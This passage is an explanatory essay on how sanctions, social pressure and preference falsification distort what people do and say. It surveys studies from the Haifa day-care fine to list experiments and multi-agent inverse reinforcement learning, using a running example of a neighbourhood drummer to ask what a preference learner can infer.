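Sanctions on one activity can also change behaviour in another while they are still in force. In *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences and Beliefs* (Engl, Riedl and Weber, 2017), participants played two public goods games side by side, and some groups faced penalties for low contributions in one of them. These groups also contributed more in the other game, by up to 30 to 40 percent of the penalties' direct effect. According to a summary published by the American Economic Association, they also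 gave more in later one-off games without enforcement. Both their own motives and their beliefs about other people had shifted. An observer who took the unpenalised game to show how people behave without sanctions would therefore have been misled.

More recent work removes almost every outside reason to obey. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) gave online participants 20 money units, then took away one per second while they moved a circle across the screen. Participants came to a red traffic light, where the rule in the instructions was to wait for green. Waiting cost them about half the money, jumping the light harmed nobody, and they were alone and anonymous. Even so, 70 percent of 4,970 people waited. Another 2,762 people first had to answer questions about how waiting would affect their earnings, and 58 percent of them waited. So some of the waiting in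 the first group was probably due to inattention, but most of it wasn't. In a version with a grey area and a cross instead of a traffic light, 60 percent followed the rule.

In four series of experiments with 14,034 participants, Gächter and colleagues found that sanctions and concern for others increased obedience further. But most obedience came from people who would follow the rule whatever others did or thought, and from people who followed it because they expected others to follow it and approve. The second motive is Bicchieri's conditional preference, so m doesn't account for the whole 58 percent. The experiments also can't show that past enforcement created the motive. Participants had learned this rule minutes earlier, so they brought a general tendency to follow rules, which might come from upbringing, evolution or both.

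### The day-care fine

In the best-known case of a sanction whose effect outlasted it, the conduct it left behind was worse. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa. When parents arrived after closing time, a teacher had to stay behind with the child. After four weeks of counting late pickups, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for being at least ten minutes late. They dropped it twelve weeks later without explanation. The average number of late pickups per centre per week was:

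| Weeks | Centres with the fine | Centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 13 to 16, end of the fine | 19.5 | 9.5 |
| 17 to 20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say they can't refute either. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and the centre might even have excluded their child. They could infer from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst penalty they faced, and they still believed this after the fine ended. On this account, the fine lowered the sanction parents expected without changing their values.

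The other explanation is about norms. Parents may have seen the teacher's patience as a kindness they shouldn't abuse. Once it had a price, it became a service they could buy as often as they liked, and they still saw it that way when the price fell to zero. On this account, their scruples weakened, so the value of m, which had counted against being late, rose towards zero.

The same researchers ran a follow-up in ten centres, this time with records for each family (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005, *The Second Day-Care Center Study*). Lateness again rose under the fine, and rose further after the fine ended. The increase was greater in families that were often late to begin with. This slightly favours the information account, since those families presumably had fewer scruples to lose. They may also have had more to gain from an extra half-hour.

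Fines for late parents don't always backfire. When the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine introduced them in 2013, late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96 (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014, *La construction d'une sanction*). The town had consulted parents first and justified the fine by the burden on staff. The charge rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income. The town could also exclude a child in extreme cases, so parents had no reason to think that paying was the worst that could happen. The figures compare only one year with the next, so it is hard to say which of these features mattered.

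In online surveys that described a day-care centre like those in Haifa, respondents said that a fine would make them late *less* often, and they returned to their original answers once the fine was gone. Answers about hypothetical pickups are weak evidence of how people would actually behave, but they are still a reason not to treat the Haifa result as the usual effect of a fine. That result may depend on the fine being small, unexplained and introduced where nobody had spelled out the consequences of being late.

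### When sanctions weaken or strengthen other motives

Economists say that an incentive *crowds out* social motives when it weakens them and *crowds in* when it strengthens them. The formula U = v + m - qs assumes that neither happens, because changing qs leaves m alone. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes relax this assumption. In slightly simplified notation, if a motive has strength w without an incentive, then with an incentive of size z it has strength

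w(1 + a + bz)

Here a is the effect of having any incentive at all, and b is the effect of each unit of incentive. Negative values mean crowding out. People with no social motive have w = 0, so they have nothing to crowd out.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes apply this to a public goods experiment by Irlenbusch and Ruchala, in which 192 German students could earn a bonus for being the highest contributor. Purely selfish players would have contributed 25 units with no bonus, 30 with a low one and 50 with a high one. The students contributed 37, 38 and 53. Total contributions rose, but the amount beyond what selfishness would explain shrank from 12 units to 8 and then to 3, a decline that the totals alone don't show. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimate that the mere presence of a bonus removed 21 percent of the social motive's effect, and that crowding out made each further unit of bonus 26 percent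 less effective than it would otherwise have been.

Colombian villagers responded differently in an experiment by Cardenas that resembled their real problem of sharing a local natural resource. Without a fine, they took 44 percent less than selfish players would have. With a small fine, they took 55 percent less than selfish players facing the same fine would have. Raising the fine made almost no further difference, which suggests it worked mainly as a reminder that overuse hurts everyone.

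Whether a sanction weakens or strengthens social motives seems to depend largely on how people interpret it. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed fifty studies and found crowding out more often than crowding in. They describe three ways in which an incentive can weaken a motive on the spot:

- People may read it as bad news about whoever imposed it. In a trust game run by Fehr and Rockenbach, investors could threaten to fine partners who returned too little money. The third of investors who had this option and declined it earned 50 percent more than those who used it.
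- It may suggest that this is a situation in which self-interest is acceptable.
- It may make people feel controlled. Children under two eagerly helped an adult reach an object, but after receiving a toy for helping, they helped 40 percent less.

By the same logic, a fine can strengthen cooperation if it comes from peers who give up their own money to defend a norm, as in Fehr and Gächter's public goods games. All these experiments involve sharing or cooperation, where people already have social motives, so they provide little evidence of how common crowding out is in areas such as shopping.

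Sanctions may also affect which motives people learn. In a model by Hwang and Bowles, people tend to adopt the motives they think are common, but incentives make generosity harder to recognise because observers can always attribute a generous act to the payment. Similarly, if visible shunning leads newcomers to assume that quiet residents are merely afraid, fewer newcomers will adopt quiet as a principle. So a sanction can spread a norm by making the conduct common, while making that conduct weaker evidence that anyone believes in the norm.

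### What a learner can recover

Suppose a learner has estimated the expected sanction and uses it to infer what a resident would prefer without it. For the drummer who is merely afraid, adding back the 15 gives -5 + 15 = 10, the private taste. For a resident who has fully internalised the norm and expects no sanction, there is nothing to add back, and the estimate stays at -5. The calculation won't recover this resident's earlier wish to drum, if there was one, and a resident who grew up on the street may never have had it.

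Most people probably fall somewhere in between. The residents below all enjoy drumming equally and score -5 under the current regime. The last two columns show what would happen if the neighbours stopped shunning and m stayed the same, using the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

| Why the resident keeps quiet | v | m | qs | U without shunning | Chance of drumming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear only | 10 | 0 | 15 | 10 | over 99% |
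| Mostly fear | 10 | -6 | 9 | 4 | 98% |
| Mostly conscience | 10 | -12 | 3 | -2 | 12% |
| Conscience only | 10 | -15 | 0 | -5 | under 1% |

The residents in the middle two rows keep quiet out of both fear and principle, and neither alone would have produced the current score. A learner can't infer from a log of quiet nights how much each contributes.

Watching what people do after a sanction ends is a useful but imperfect test. If m is -12 and qs is 12, conscience and fear would each be enough to keep the resident quiet. Ending the shunning would barely change the resident's behaviour, so the learner might wrongly conclude that the resident had never been afraid. Removing a sanction can also change m, because the resident may take it as a sign that the neighbours no longer think noise is wrong.

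The timing of the change gives only a rough clue to whether people had been acting from fear or conscience. Conscience may fade slowly, if it fades at all, but fear can also fade slowly when people need time to learn that they are safe. In Haifa, lateness took several weeks to climb after the fine began, as one would expect if parents were cautiously testing how much the centres would tolerate. A learner that saw the same slow drift on the drummer's street couldn't tell whether the residents were losing a principle or gradually discovering that nobody would shun them.

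## How social pressure changes what people say they want

If a learner can't tell from a log of quiet nights whether residents keep quiet out of fear or conscience, it might ask them what they want. Suppose the residents meet to discuss lifting their street's rule against noise after dark. The drummer wants the rule lifted, but the neighbours may shun anyone who says so, just as they would shun anyone who drums, so the drummer praises silence instead.

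Kuran defines *preference falsification* as expressing a preference other than one's private one because of perceived social pressure. The drummer who says they want quiet because of this pressure is supplying false information, which a learner would count as a vote for quiet. The term doesn't cover a resident who skips the meeting, because that resident only withholds information. It also doesn't cover a doctor who hides bad news from a patient, because the doctor is lying but isn't concealing a wish.

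### Choosing what to say

In Kuran's 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, people deciding what to say in public weigh the outcome they want, their reputation, and the value of speaking their mind. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) left out the outcome, on the grounds that one ordinary person's voice hardly affects it.

If that is right, what people say can be a worse guide to their tastes than what they do. To stop the drumming, a sanction has to outweigh the 10 units of pleasure the drummer gets from it. Telling a meeting "I'd like to drum" gives none of that pleasure, so the drummer's private taste affects the statement only by making it uncomfortable to say the opposite. If the neighbours punish words as harshly as deeds, a sanction too weak to stop the drumming may still stop the drummer from defending it.

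In the 1989 model, a person's private preference x lies between 0, complete support for the existing order, and 1, complete support for replacing it. In public, people side with one camp or the other. If a person expects a share S of the population to oppose the existing order publicly, the two positions are worth

Support: f(1 - S) + N(1 - x)

Oppose: F(S) + N(x)

The functions f and F give the reputational reward for joining each camp. Each rises with the size of its camp, because the members supply the approval and company. N is the satisfaction a person gets from integrity, which rises as their public position gets closer to their private one.

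To see what this implies, let each camp's reward be 10 units times its share of the street, and let integrity be worth 10 units times the closeness of the match. A resident then speaks against the noise rule if

10S + 10x ≥ 10(1 - S) + 10(1 - x)

which simplifies to S ≥ 1 - x. A resident with x = 0.8 will speak up once 20 percent of the street does. Kuran calls this kind of switching point a threshold. Each person who passes it raises S, and with it the reward that everyone else would get for speaking up.

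Without the integrity term, everybody would switch sides the moment the opposition became the larger camp. Kuran's model, which includes this term, predicts that people who sincerely like the old order will hold out longest. In Iran, some supporters of the Shah stuck with him at great personal risk even after he fell.

### From one dissenter to nine

Kuran's 1991 article on the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe, *Now out of Never*, gives an example of ten people who each speak up once the share of the group dissenting reaches their threshold. The thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent. The person with a threshold of 0 speaks up unprompted, which brings dissent to 10 percent. Everyone else has a threshold of at least 20 percent, so dissent stops there.

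If one of the two people with a threshold of 20 had a threshold of 10 instead, that person would join the first dissenter. Dissent would then reach 20 percent, which is enough for the other person at 20 to join. That would bring it to 30 percent, enough for the person at 30, and so on until everyone dissents except the person with a threshold of 100.

Suppose these ten people live on the drummer's street, and their private preferences follow the simple rule above. A learner records what each resident says about the noise rule and fits a single score to the group, as in the Boltzmann formula. When 10 percent speak against the noise rule, the score for lifting it is log(0.1/0.9), or about -2.2. The table compares the score with the residents' average private preference.

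| Situation | Residents publicly against the rule | Learned score for lifting it | Average private preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original thresholds | 1 | -2.2 | 0.53 |
| One threshold falls from 20 to 10 | 9 | +2.2 | 0.54 |
| Original thresholds, but everyone expects 20 percent dissent | 9 | +2.2 | 0.53 |
| One threshold of 0 and nine of 20 | 1 | -2.2 | 0.82 |

A learner trained just before the change in threshold would conclude that the residents strongly favour the rule. One trained just after would conclude the reverse, although only one resident's private preference has changed, from 0.8 to 0.9. In the third row nobody's preference has changed, but a false rumour that two residents oppose the rule is enough to produce nine real opponents. The last row may be more worrying, because the residents have turned heavily against the rule and the learner has no evidence of it.

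The later record also misrepresents what residents want. In a secret ballot before or after the threshold fell, five residents would have voted to lift the rule, four would have voted to keep it, and one would have been undecided. Before the threshold fell, four of the five opponents pretended to support the rule. Afterwards, three of the four supporters pretended to oppose it. Some of the dissent in a sudden outpouring may therefore come from people who are now hiding their support.

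The size of a cascade also depends on individual thresholds, which an average doesn't show. If the other resident with a threshold of 20 had needed 30 instead, lowering one threshold to 10 would have produced two dissenters rather than nine. Macy and Evtushenko describe the same fragility in a crowd of 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99. All 100 end up joining in, but small changes to the distribution can stall the cascade.

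Kuran's historical evidence is largely about well-informed people who badly misjudged revolutions. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah left Iran, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. As late as December 1978, aides to Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, were looking for a country to take him in when his French visa expired the following April.

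Such surprises fit the model, but they would also fit a rapid change in what people privately wanted. People may also have complained openly and lacked only a good moment to act together. Telling these explanations apart requires a measure of private opinion from before the collapse.

### Asking without exposing the answer

In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) set out four conditions that must all hold before fear of judgement or punishment distorts a survey answer. The respondent must have somebody in mind, such as the interviewer, a spouse within earshot or the police. The respondent must also believe that this person could work out the answer at least roughly, prefers a particular answer, and could judge or punish them for giving a different one.

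These conditions closely match the parts of the expected sanction: the chance that someone notices, the chance that they disapprove, and how much it hurts. But Blair and colleagues also allow that "someone" to be the respondent, who may not want to admit something even in private. Here, that reluctance is part of conscience, m, rather than fear of others.

Most techniques for getting franker answers try to prevent an answer from being traced to the person who gave it. In a *list experiment*, respondents say how many items on a list apply to them without saying which ones. The political scientist Eric Kramon included one in a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the country's 2007 election. A control group heard four fairly harmless items, such as whether politicians had put up posters nearby. A second group heard the same four plus an item about receiving money from a party or politician. A third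 group heard the four plus an item about having voted for someone because of such money.

Respondents were assigned to lists at random, so the groups should match on the four shared items, and any difference in the average count should come from the fifth. The counts that Blair and colleagues reprint give averages of 1.73 for the control group, 1.93 for the group asked about receiving money and 1.96 for the group asked about being swayed by it. The resulting estimates are that about 20 percent received money and about 23 percent were swayed by it. The second share can't really be larger than the first, since nobody can be swayed by money they didn't get, but the three-point gap is well within the margin of error.

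When asked directly, about as many people admitted taking money as the list experiment implied, but clearly fewer admitted that it had influenced their vote. Respondents seem to have been ashamed of letting the money influence their vote, but not of taking it.

In one version of *randomised response*, each respondent secretly rolls a die, says "yes" on a 1 and "no" on a 6 whatever the truth, and otherwise answers honestly. If a share π would honestly say yes, the expected share of yeses is 1/6 + (4/6)π, so when 40 percent say yes, the estimate of π is 35 percent. A yes doesn't prove that a respondent's honest answer is yes, but in this example it raises the probability from 35 to 73 percent. A nervous respondent might reasonably find that too revealing.

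Interviewers can also let people answer privately, using a secret ballot, a screen, questions played through headphones or an online form. These methods add no random noise, but they often hide the answer only from people in the room. The researchers, and perhaps the government, may still be able to link the answer to a name.

All these techniques hide the answer from other people but not from the respondent, so at best they remove the expected sanction, qs, and leave m in place. A resident who has come to believe that night noise is wrong will say so on a secret ballot too, even if the belief began as fear.

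### How much people misreport

Blair and colleagues searched for every list experiment up to the end of 2017 and found 487. They analysed the 264 in which researchers had predicted the direction of the bias and had also asked the question directly. They measured bias as the share of people who report something when asked directly minus the share estimated from the list. A negative number means people under-report when asked directly.

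| Topic | Predicted error | Average bias in percentage points (95% interval) | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Over-reporting | +14 (+7 to +21) | 21 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | Under-reporting | -8 (-16 to 0) | 13 |
| Vote buying | Under-reporting | -8 (-13 to -4) | 19 |
| Voter turnout | Over-reporting | +7 (-1 to +14) | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Under-reporting | +4 (-2 to +9) | 9 |
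| Religious prejudice | Under-reporting | -1 (-7 to +4) | 12 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Under-reporting | -1 (-8 to +6) | 16 |

Most of the averages are under 10 points. The results for prejudice surprised Blair and colleagues, because researchers had widely expected people to hide racist views from interviewers. If anything, respondents admitted to slightly more prejudice when asked directly. As Kuran would expect, the clearest distortion appears in countries where the wrong answer could lead to prison. Even there, the average is 14 points, well below the 40-point gap between public and private opposition on the ten-person street.

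The main reason for caution about list experiments is noise. Only half the sample hears the sensitive item, and the other items add variation to the answers. With 2,000 respondents, Blair and colleagues put the standard error at 1.1 points for a typical direct question and 4.1 points for a list experiment. The variance of the list estimate is therefore about 14 times as large, so a list experiment would need about 28,000 people to match the precision of asking 2,000 directly. According to *Errata*, a later list of corrections to their paper, a direct question put to 1,000 respondents will usually be closer to the truth if its bias is below 5.6 points.

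By this standard, 98 of the 264 experiments were so small that the researchers would probably have done better to ask directly. A learner that corrected every answer for suspected social pressure could easily make its estimates worse. This supports taking stated preferences at face value on ordinary topics, although people paid to rate AI outputs may have a different audience in mind from these survey respondents.

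The same noise makes it hard to show that a bias is absent. A study with 1,000 respondents has an 80 percent chance of detecting a bias only if the bias exceeds 16 points. Blair and colleagues cautiously conclude that they can rule out average biases as large as 10 or 15 points in most cases. Individual studies may still have much larger biases, and some failed list experiments were probably never published.

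Opposite errors can also cancel out in an average. People hide racist views in some circles and flaunt them in others. If 10 percent of a sample pretend to be more tolerant and another 10 percent pretend to be less tolerant, the average bias is zero, though a fifth of the answers are false. A small average bias is therefore only partly reassuring when the goal is to learn what each person prefers.

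Researchers can check what people say about some behaviour against records, but no comparable record exists for private opinions, such as what someone thinks of a noise rule. In 1952, 74 percent of respondents to an American election survey said they had voted, while official turnout was 63 percent. Some respondents may have misremembered, which a list experiment cannot correct. A review of studies of clinically confirmed drug users found that 30 to 70 percent under-reported their drug use.

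### Misjudging what others think

Everyone in a community might want a rule gone while believing that everyone else wants to keep it. Social psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found something close to it in Saudi Arabia, where husbands have typically had the final say over whether their wives work. Their paper, *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), reports an experiment with 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh.

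Answering anonymously, 87 percent of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed, with a reward for accuracy, how many others in their session had agreed, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure. Every participant then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had heard the figure, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of those who hadn't. Three to five months later, the wives of 16 percent of the informed men had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent in the other group. The difference in the wives' employment was too small to distinguish from chance.

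An observer who inferred these husbands' preferences from their wives' employment would have made a serious mistake, because many of the men apparently had no objection to their wives working and merely thought that their neighbours did. The experiment doesn't establish that fear of the neighbours was the only reason, since learning that most men approve might also persuade someone that a job is safe or respectable. Some of the 87 percent may also have told university researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The choice of the service is less open to this doubt, because the men who chose it gave up a gift card.

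Later work has found similar misjudgements in many places. Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*. About 69 percent of respondents said they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming. On average, respondents guessed that only 43 percent of people in their country would.

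Gaps like this can appear even when nobody is hiding their views. People who don't know how common a view is often guess near 50 percent, which is too low when a large majority holds it. If half the men in Riyadh had known the true figure of 87 percent and the other half had guessed 50, the average guess would have been 68.5 percent. In the climate survey, some people may also have exaggerated their own generosity, in which case their guesses about others were closer to the truth than they appear. But the reason the neighbours seem stricter than they are makes little difference to the drummer.

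### Enforcing a norm one dislikes

Such mistakes can persist because people sometimes enforce norms they privately dislike. In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy (2009) put participants under social pressure to agree with a group's judgement, of wines in one experiment and of an academic text in another. Participants who gave in then publicly criticised a lone dissenter whose view was closer to their own private view.

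Willer and colleagues propose that people enforce norms they privately reject because conformity alone looks suspicious. Someone who praises silence may just be afraid, but if they also scold a neighbour for playing the trumpet, they appear to mean it. In a third experiment, observers took enforcement as a sign of genuine support. Similarly, under communism in Eastern Europe, citizens who wanted to prove their loyalty joined in vilifying dissidents they privately admired.

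False enforcement keeps the expected sanction high even when few people want the norm. It also makes enforcement unreliable evidence of what people want. Participants in the public goods games paid to punish free riders anonymously, so a wish to impress the others can't explain the punishment. But a resident of the street who complains about drumming may want quiet, or may only want the neighbours to think so. A learner that treats every complaint as a sincere preference will conclude that the street is full of people who hate noise, even though the drummer may be among those complaining most.

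### Whether private answers are truer

What people say in private may not be their real preference. A researcher who promises anonymity is still an audience, and people may tailor their answers to that researcher. Anonymity can also lead people to express a passing resentment that they would reject on reflection. Others may have no settled view until someone asks. Blair and colleagues' method assumes that each respondent has a single true answer, and they acknowledge that this assumption fails for people who hold no specific attitude.

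Kuran's model doesn't need to assume that people's secret answers express a truer self. He defines a private preference as the position someone would take in a secret ballot, which is a prediction about behaviour under particular conditions and can be right or wrong on those terms. It is useful for a preference learner to know that a street's residents would vote one way by a show of hands and another way on paper. But no survey technique can settle whether the paper vote is the one to satisfy, because that is a moral question.

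Private and public views also become harder to separate over time. In his 1995 book, Kuran argues that people who falsify their preferences have to falsify their reasons as well. The drummer who praises silence has to mention sleep and children, and can't mention how much fun drumming is. Newcomers hear only the case for quiet. After a generation, the street's residents may sincerely support the rule because they have never heard the case against it, and a secret ballot would then give the same result as a show of hands.

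A more practical complaint is that anyone losing an argument can claim that a silent majority agrees with them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports several conversations in which people told him they had never liked diversity programmes but couldn't say so until now. They may have been hiding their views before or may be adjusting them to a new climate, and we can't tell which from their word alone.

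Kuran's theory is hard to refute. He has said that a theory that accurately predicted when revolutions would happen would disprove his claim that they will keep surprising people. But revolutions would also keep surprising people if forecasters were simply bad at predicting them.

Claims that people hide their preferences are easier to test when they are specific. After Donald Trump's unexpected victory in 2016, a popular explanation was that "shy" supporters had misled pollsters. Alexander Coppock tested this with a nationally representative list experiment and found no evidence that Trump's supporters had been hiding their support. A claim that people are falsifying their preferences should at least name the audience they fear and predict how their answers will change when that audience can't see those answers. If the answers stay the same in a large enough sample, fear of that audience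 probably isn't shaping them.

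## What can be inferred from choices made under sanction

A survey can keep a resident's answers private from the neighbours, but a system that learns only from behaviour needs another way to separate the neighbours' influence from the resident's own taste. A record of ordinary nights isn't enough to separate them.

Compare two residents on different streets. One is the drummer, with a taste of 10 for drumming and an expected sanction of 15. The other finds drumming a chore, with a taste of -5, and has neighbours who wouldn't mind it. Neither has scruples about noise, so both have a total of U = -5. With the choice-noise parameter β at 0.5, which makes people less consistent than the β = 1 of the earlier examples, the Boltzmann formula gives both the same chance of drumming:

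P = 1/(1 + exp(-0.5 × -5)) = 1/(1 + exp(2.5)) = 0.076

Each drums on 7.6 percent of nights. Any log of their nights is equally probable under both descriptions, so a learner that starts with even odds between the descriptions still has even odds after observing a million nights.

Suppose all the neighbours go away for a night and the residents know it. The keen drummer's total rises to 10, and the chance of drumming rises to 1/(1 + exp(-5)), or 99.3 percent. The chance for the resident who dislikes drumming stays at 7.6 percent. If a resident drums that night, the odds shift by about 13 to 1 towards the keen drummer. If the resident stays quiet, the odds shift by almost 140 to 1 towards the one who dislikes drumming. The learner gets more evidence from this one night than from a million nights with the neighbours at home.

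### What has to vary

The log odds of drumming equal βU, which for the drummer is -2.5 when the neighbours are home and 5 when they are away. If β is known to be 0.5, dividing by it gives totals of -5 and 10, and the difference of 15 is the expected sanction. If β is unknown, the learner can still infer that the sanction is 1.5 times as strong as the taste, because the neighbours' presence lowers the log odds by 7.5 and the taste alone accounts for 5. To express either in money, the learner would need data on how the drummer responds to payment, which is why DellaVigna and colleagues paid some households to answer surveys.

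The comparison works only if the neighbours' absence changes the sanction and nothing else. If they always leave in August, when the resident has more energy for drumming, the learner will attribute the extra drumming caused by that energy to their absence. The resident also has to know that the neighbours have left, since q is the resident's own estimate. And the learner needs accurate information about how much of the audience has gone. If the expected sanction only halves, to 7.5, the total is 2.5 and the resident drums on 78 percent of nights. A learner that treated this as behaviour without an audience would estimate the taste at 2.5 instead of 10.

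To separate the parts of a preference, we generally need to see how choices change with who is watching, which group is present or what the group enforces. Some changes remove several parts at once. For example, playing an electronic drum kit through headphones gives the neighbours nothing to punish and breaks no rule about noise. The table shows a resident who enjoys drumming (v = 10), has some scruples about it (m = -6) and has a somewhat stronger fear of the neighbours (qs = 9).

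| Setting | What counts | Total | Chance of drumming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones | v | 10 | 99.3% |
| Ordinary drums, neighbours away | v + m | 4 | 88.1% |
| Ordinary drums, neighbours at home | v + m - qs | -5 | 7.6% |

Subtracting each total from the one above it gives 6 for the scruple and 9 for the fear. These figures assume that headphones are as much fun as real drums and that the scruple is about noise at night itself. If the resident only thinks it wrong to wake people, the scruple no longer applies when the neighbours are gone, and the learner will count it as fear.

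### Consequences that arrive later

Shunning usually comes after the drumming, so a learner might treat it as a change in the state of the street. Suppose that drumming tonight makes the street unfriendly tomorrow, that an unfriendly day costs the drummer 20, and that the drummer gives tomorrow three-quarters of the weight of today. The delayed cost is then 0.75 × 20 = 15, as before. Even if the learner knows exactly how the neighbours react, two quite different sets of rewards fit the drummer's behaviour equally well:

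| Situation and action | Drumming is fun, hostility hurts | Drumming is a chore, hostility is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly street, drum | 10 | -5 |
| Friendly street, stay quiet | 0 | 0 |
| Unfriendly street, drum | -10 | -5 |
| Unfriendly street, stay quiet | -20 | 0 |

Rawat and Rust give a general method for constructing such pairs. It assigns any number h to each state and adds γh(next state) - h(current state) to the reward, where γ is the weight on the next period's reward. In this example, h is 0 for the friendly street and -20 for the unfriendly one. Over the whole future, the discounted additions sum to -h(current state) whatever the person does, so their choices don't change.

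The equivalence holds only while the neighbours keep reacting the same way. If they stopped reacting, someone with the rewards in the left column would drum and someone with those in the right column wouldn't. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that watching someone in two environments can resolve this ambiguity, except for a constant added to every reward, if the consequences of actions differ enough between the two.

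The learner can make some predictions without knowing which set of rewards is correct. If a bandleader offered the resident a nightly fee worth 6, the total would be 1 under either set, and the resident would drum on 62 percent of nights. The learner can therefore predict the effect of a fee on this street, but not the effect of tolerance.

### Watching people in different company

A change of company can serve as a change of environment. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use this to separate what people want for themselves from how much they care about others. In their model, agent i in a group of n has the reward

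R(i) = r(i) + λ(i) × (sum of the others' r)/(n - 1)

The *intrinsic reward* r(i) is what the agent gets for itself, and λ(i) is its altruism. An agent with λ = 0 ignores other people. With λ = 1, it gives their average reward as much weight as its own, and with λ = -1, it values harming them as much as helping itself. The model assumes that agents know one another's intrinsic rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone. It also assumes that an agent's intrinsic reward depends only on its own action and the state of the world, so the drummer's noise could affect the neighbours' intrinsic rewards only by changing the state of the street.

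A one-off choice shows why a single group isn't enough. Suppose the drummer fears nobody but cares about the one neighbour within earshot, who would lose 30 from the noise. A total of -5 tells the learner only that

r - 30λ = -5

The drummer might enjoy drumming and care moderately about the neighbour (r = 10, λ = 0.5), or dislike drumming and not care at all (r = -5, λ = 0). Both possibilities satisfy r - 30λ = -5. If the drummer then spends a week beside someone who would lose only 10, and the total there is 5, the learner also knows that r - 10λ = 5. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 20λ = 10, so λ = 0.5 and r = 10.

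This example takes the neighbours' losses as given. Villin and Dimitrakakis also infer those losses from the neighbours' own choices and allow for consequences over time, which brings back the ambiguity of the friendly and unfriendly streets. They prove that this ambiguity remains in a single group even if the learner already knows how altruistic everyone is.

Suppose, then, that the learner watches the same agent in groups A and B. A false reward function has to fit both, so it needs adjustments h for group A and h' for group B that change the agent's reward in the same way. For every action a, this requires

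(I - γT_A(a))h = (I - γT_B(a))h'

T_A(a) is the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the agent does a and the rest of group A behave as usual. T_B(a) is the same for group B, and I is the identity matrix. Setting every entry of h and h' to the same number always solves the equation. The *rank condition* is that there are no other solutions. To check it, an analyst puts I - γT_A(a) and I - γT_B(a) side by side for each action, then stacks the results into one matrix. With S states, this matrix has 2S columns, and the condition holds when its rank is 2S - 1.

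The drummer's street has two states, so the rank must be 3. It is 3 if group A turns unfriendly after drumming and group B stays friendly regardless. If both groups turn unfriendly in the same way, the rank is only 2, and watching group B adds no information. A learner could observe the drummer on a dozen equally strict streets and still not discover that the drummer likes drumming.

If an agent cares only about itself, observing it in two groups that satisfy the condition is enough to recover its intrinsic rewards up to a constant. If it also cares about other people, the learner must determine their rewards too. By the main theorem, a learner that observes each of n + 1 agents in two suitable groups can recover everyone's altruism exactly and their intrinsic rewards up to a constant. In the best case, this takes three groups.

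The proof covers three ways a mistake about someone's altruism could go unnoticed. Different values for future states can't hide the mistake, because the rank condition allows those values to shift only by a constant. A change in the agent's own intrinsic reward could hide it only if the change differed from group to group. Rescaling other people's rewards would make the predictions of their behavior wrong.

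Villin and Dimitrakakis then tested whether the advantage holds with limited data. They ran simulated games with random rules, and a kitchen game in which two of three chefs work each shift. Their best method estimates how the agents behave, then looks for rewards that would make this behaviour nearly optimal. It received the same total number of demonstrations whether these came from one group or several. In the table, an error of 1 is as bad as guessing.

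| What the method estimated | Error with several groups | Error with one group |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism, random three-player games | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Altruism, kitchen | 0.008 | 0.076 |
| Intrinsic rewards, kitchen | 0.016 | 0.225 |

In three-player games, a method that fitted equilibrium behaviour directly did surprisingly well with data from a single group. Its altruism error was 0.059, compared with 0.040 when it had data from several groups. Its prior assumptions about likely rewards may have supplied information that behaviour alone can't. The method was less reliable with four players. Using more groups didn't always help, because splitting a fixed number of demonstrations among them leaves less evidence about each group.

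The chefs in the kitchen game were all selfish or mildly antisocial. Villin and Dimitrakakis used the inferred rewards to build an artificial partner whose altruism they could set. With demonstrations from all three pairings, the partner closely matched one built from the true rewards, even at levels of altruism that no chef had shown. Raising the altruism setting did not make partners built with a rival method, which learned from one pairing, more helpful, and sometimes made them less helpful. Trying harder to give a chef what it wants can do harm if the partner has misjudged what that is.

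All these agents were simulated and followed the reward formula. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that the rank condition is hard to check in practice and that an observer can't freely choose who meets whom. People also choose their own company. If the keenest drummers move to tolerant streets, comparing different residents across streets will exaggerate the effect of tolerance.

### From kindness to fear

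The formula has no term for sanctions. If the neighbours would lose 15 on average from the noise, λ = 1 would fit the drummer's silence, since 10 - 15 = -5. A drummer who kept quiet out of fear would therefore look like someone who cares about the neighbours as much as about themselves. A useful test would be a night when the neighbours can hear drums but can't tell whose they are, because a frightened drummer would then play and a kind one would still keep quiet.

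To cover sanctions, the model would need another term for the total sanction the agent expects from everyone present. This term would depend on what the agent does, who can see it, and what the agent believes. Those beliefs may be wrong, so it wouldn't be enough to assume that agents know one another's rewards.

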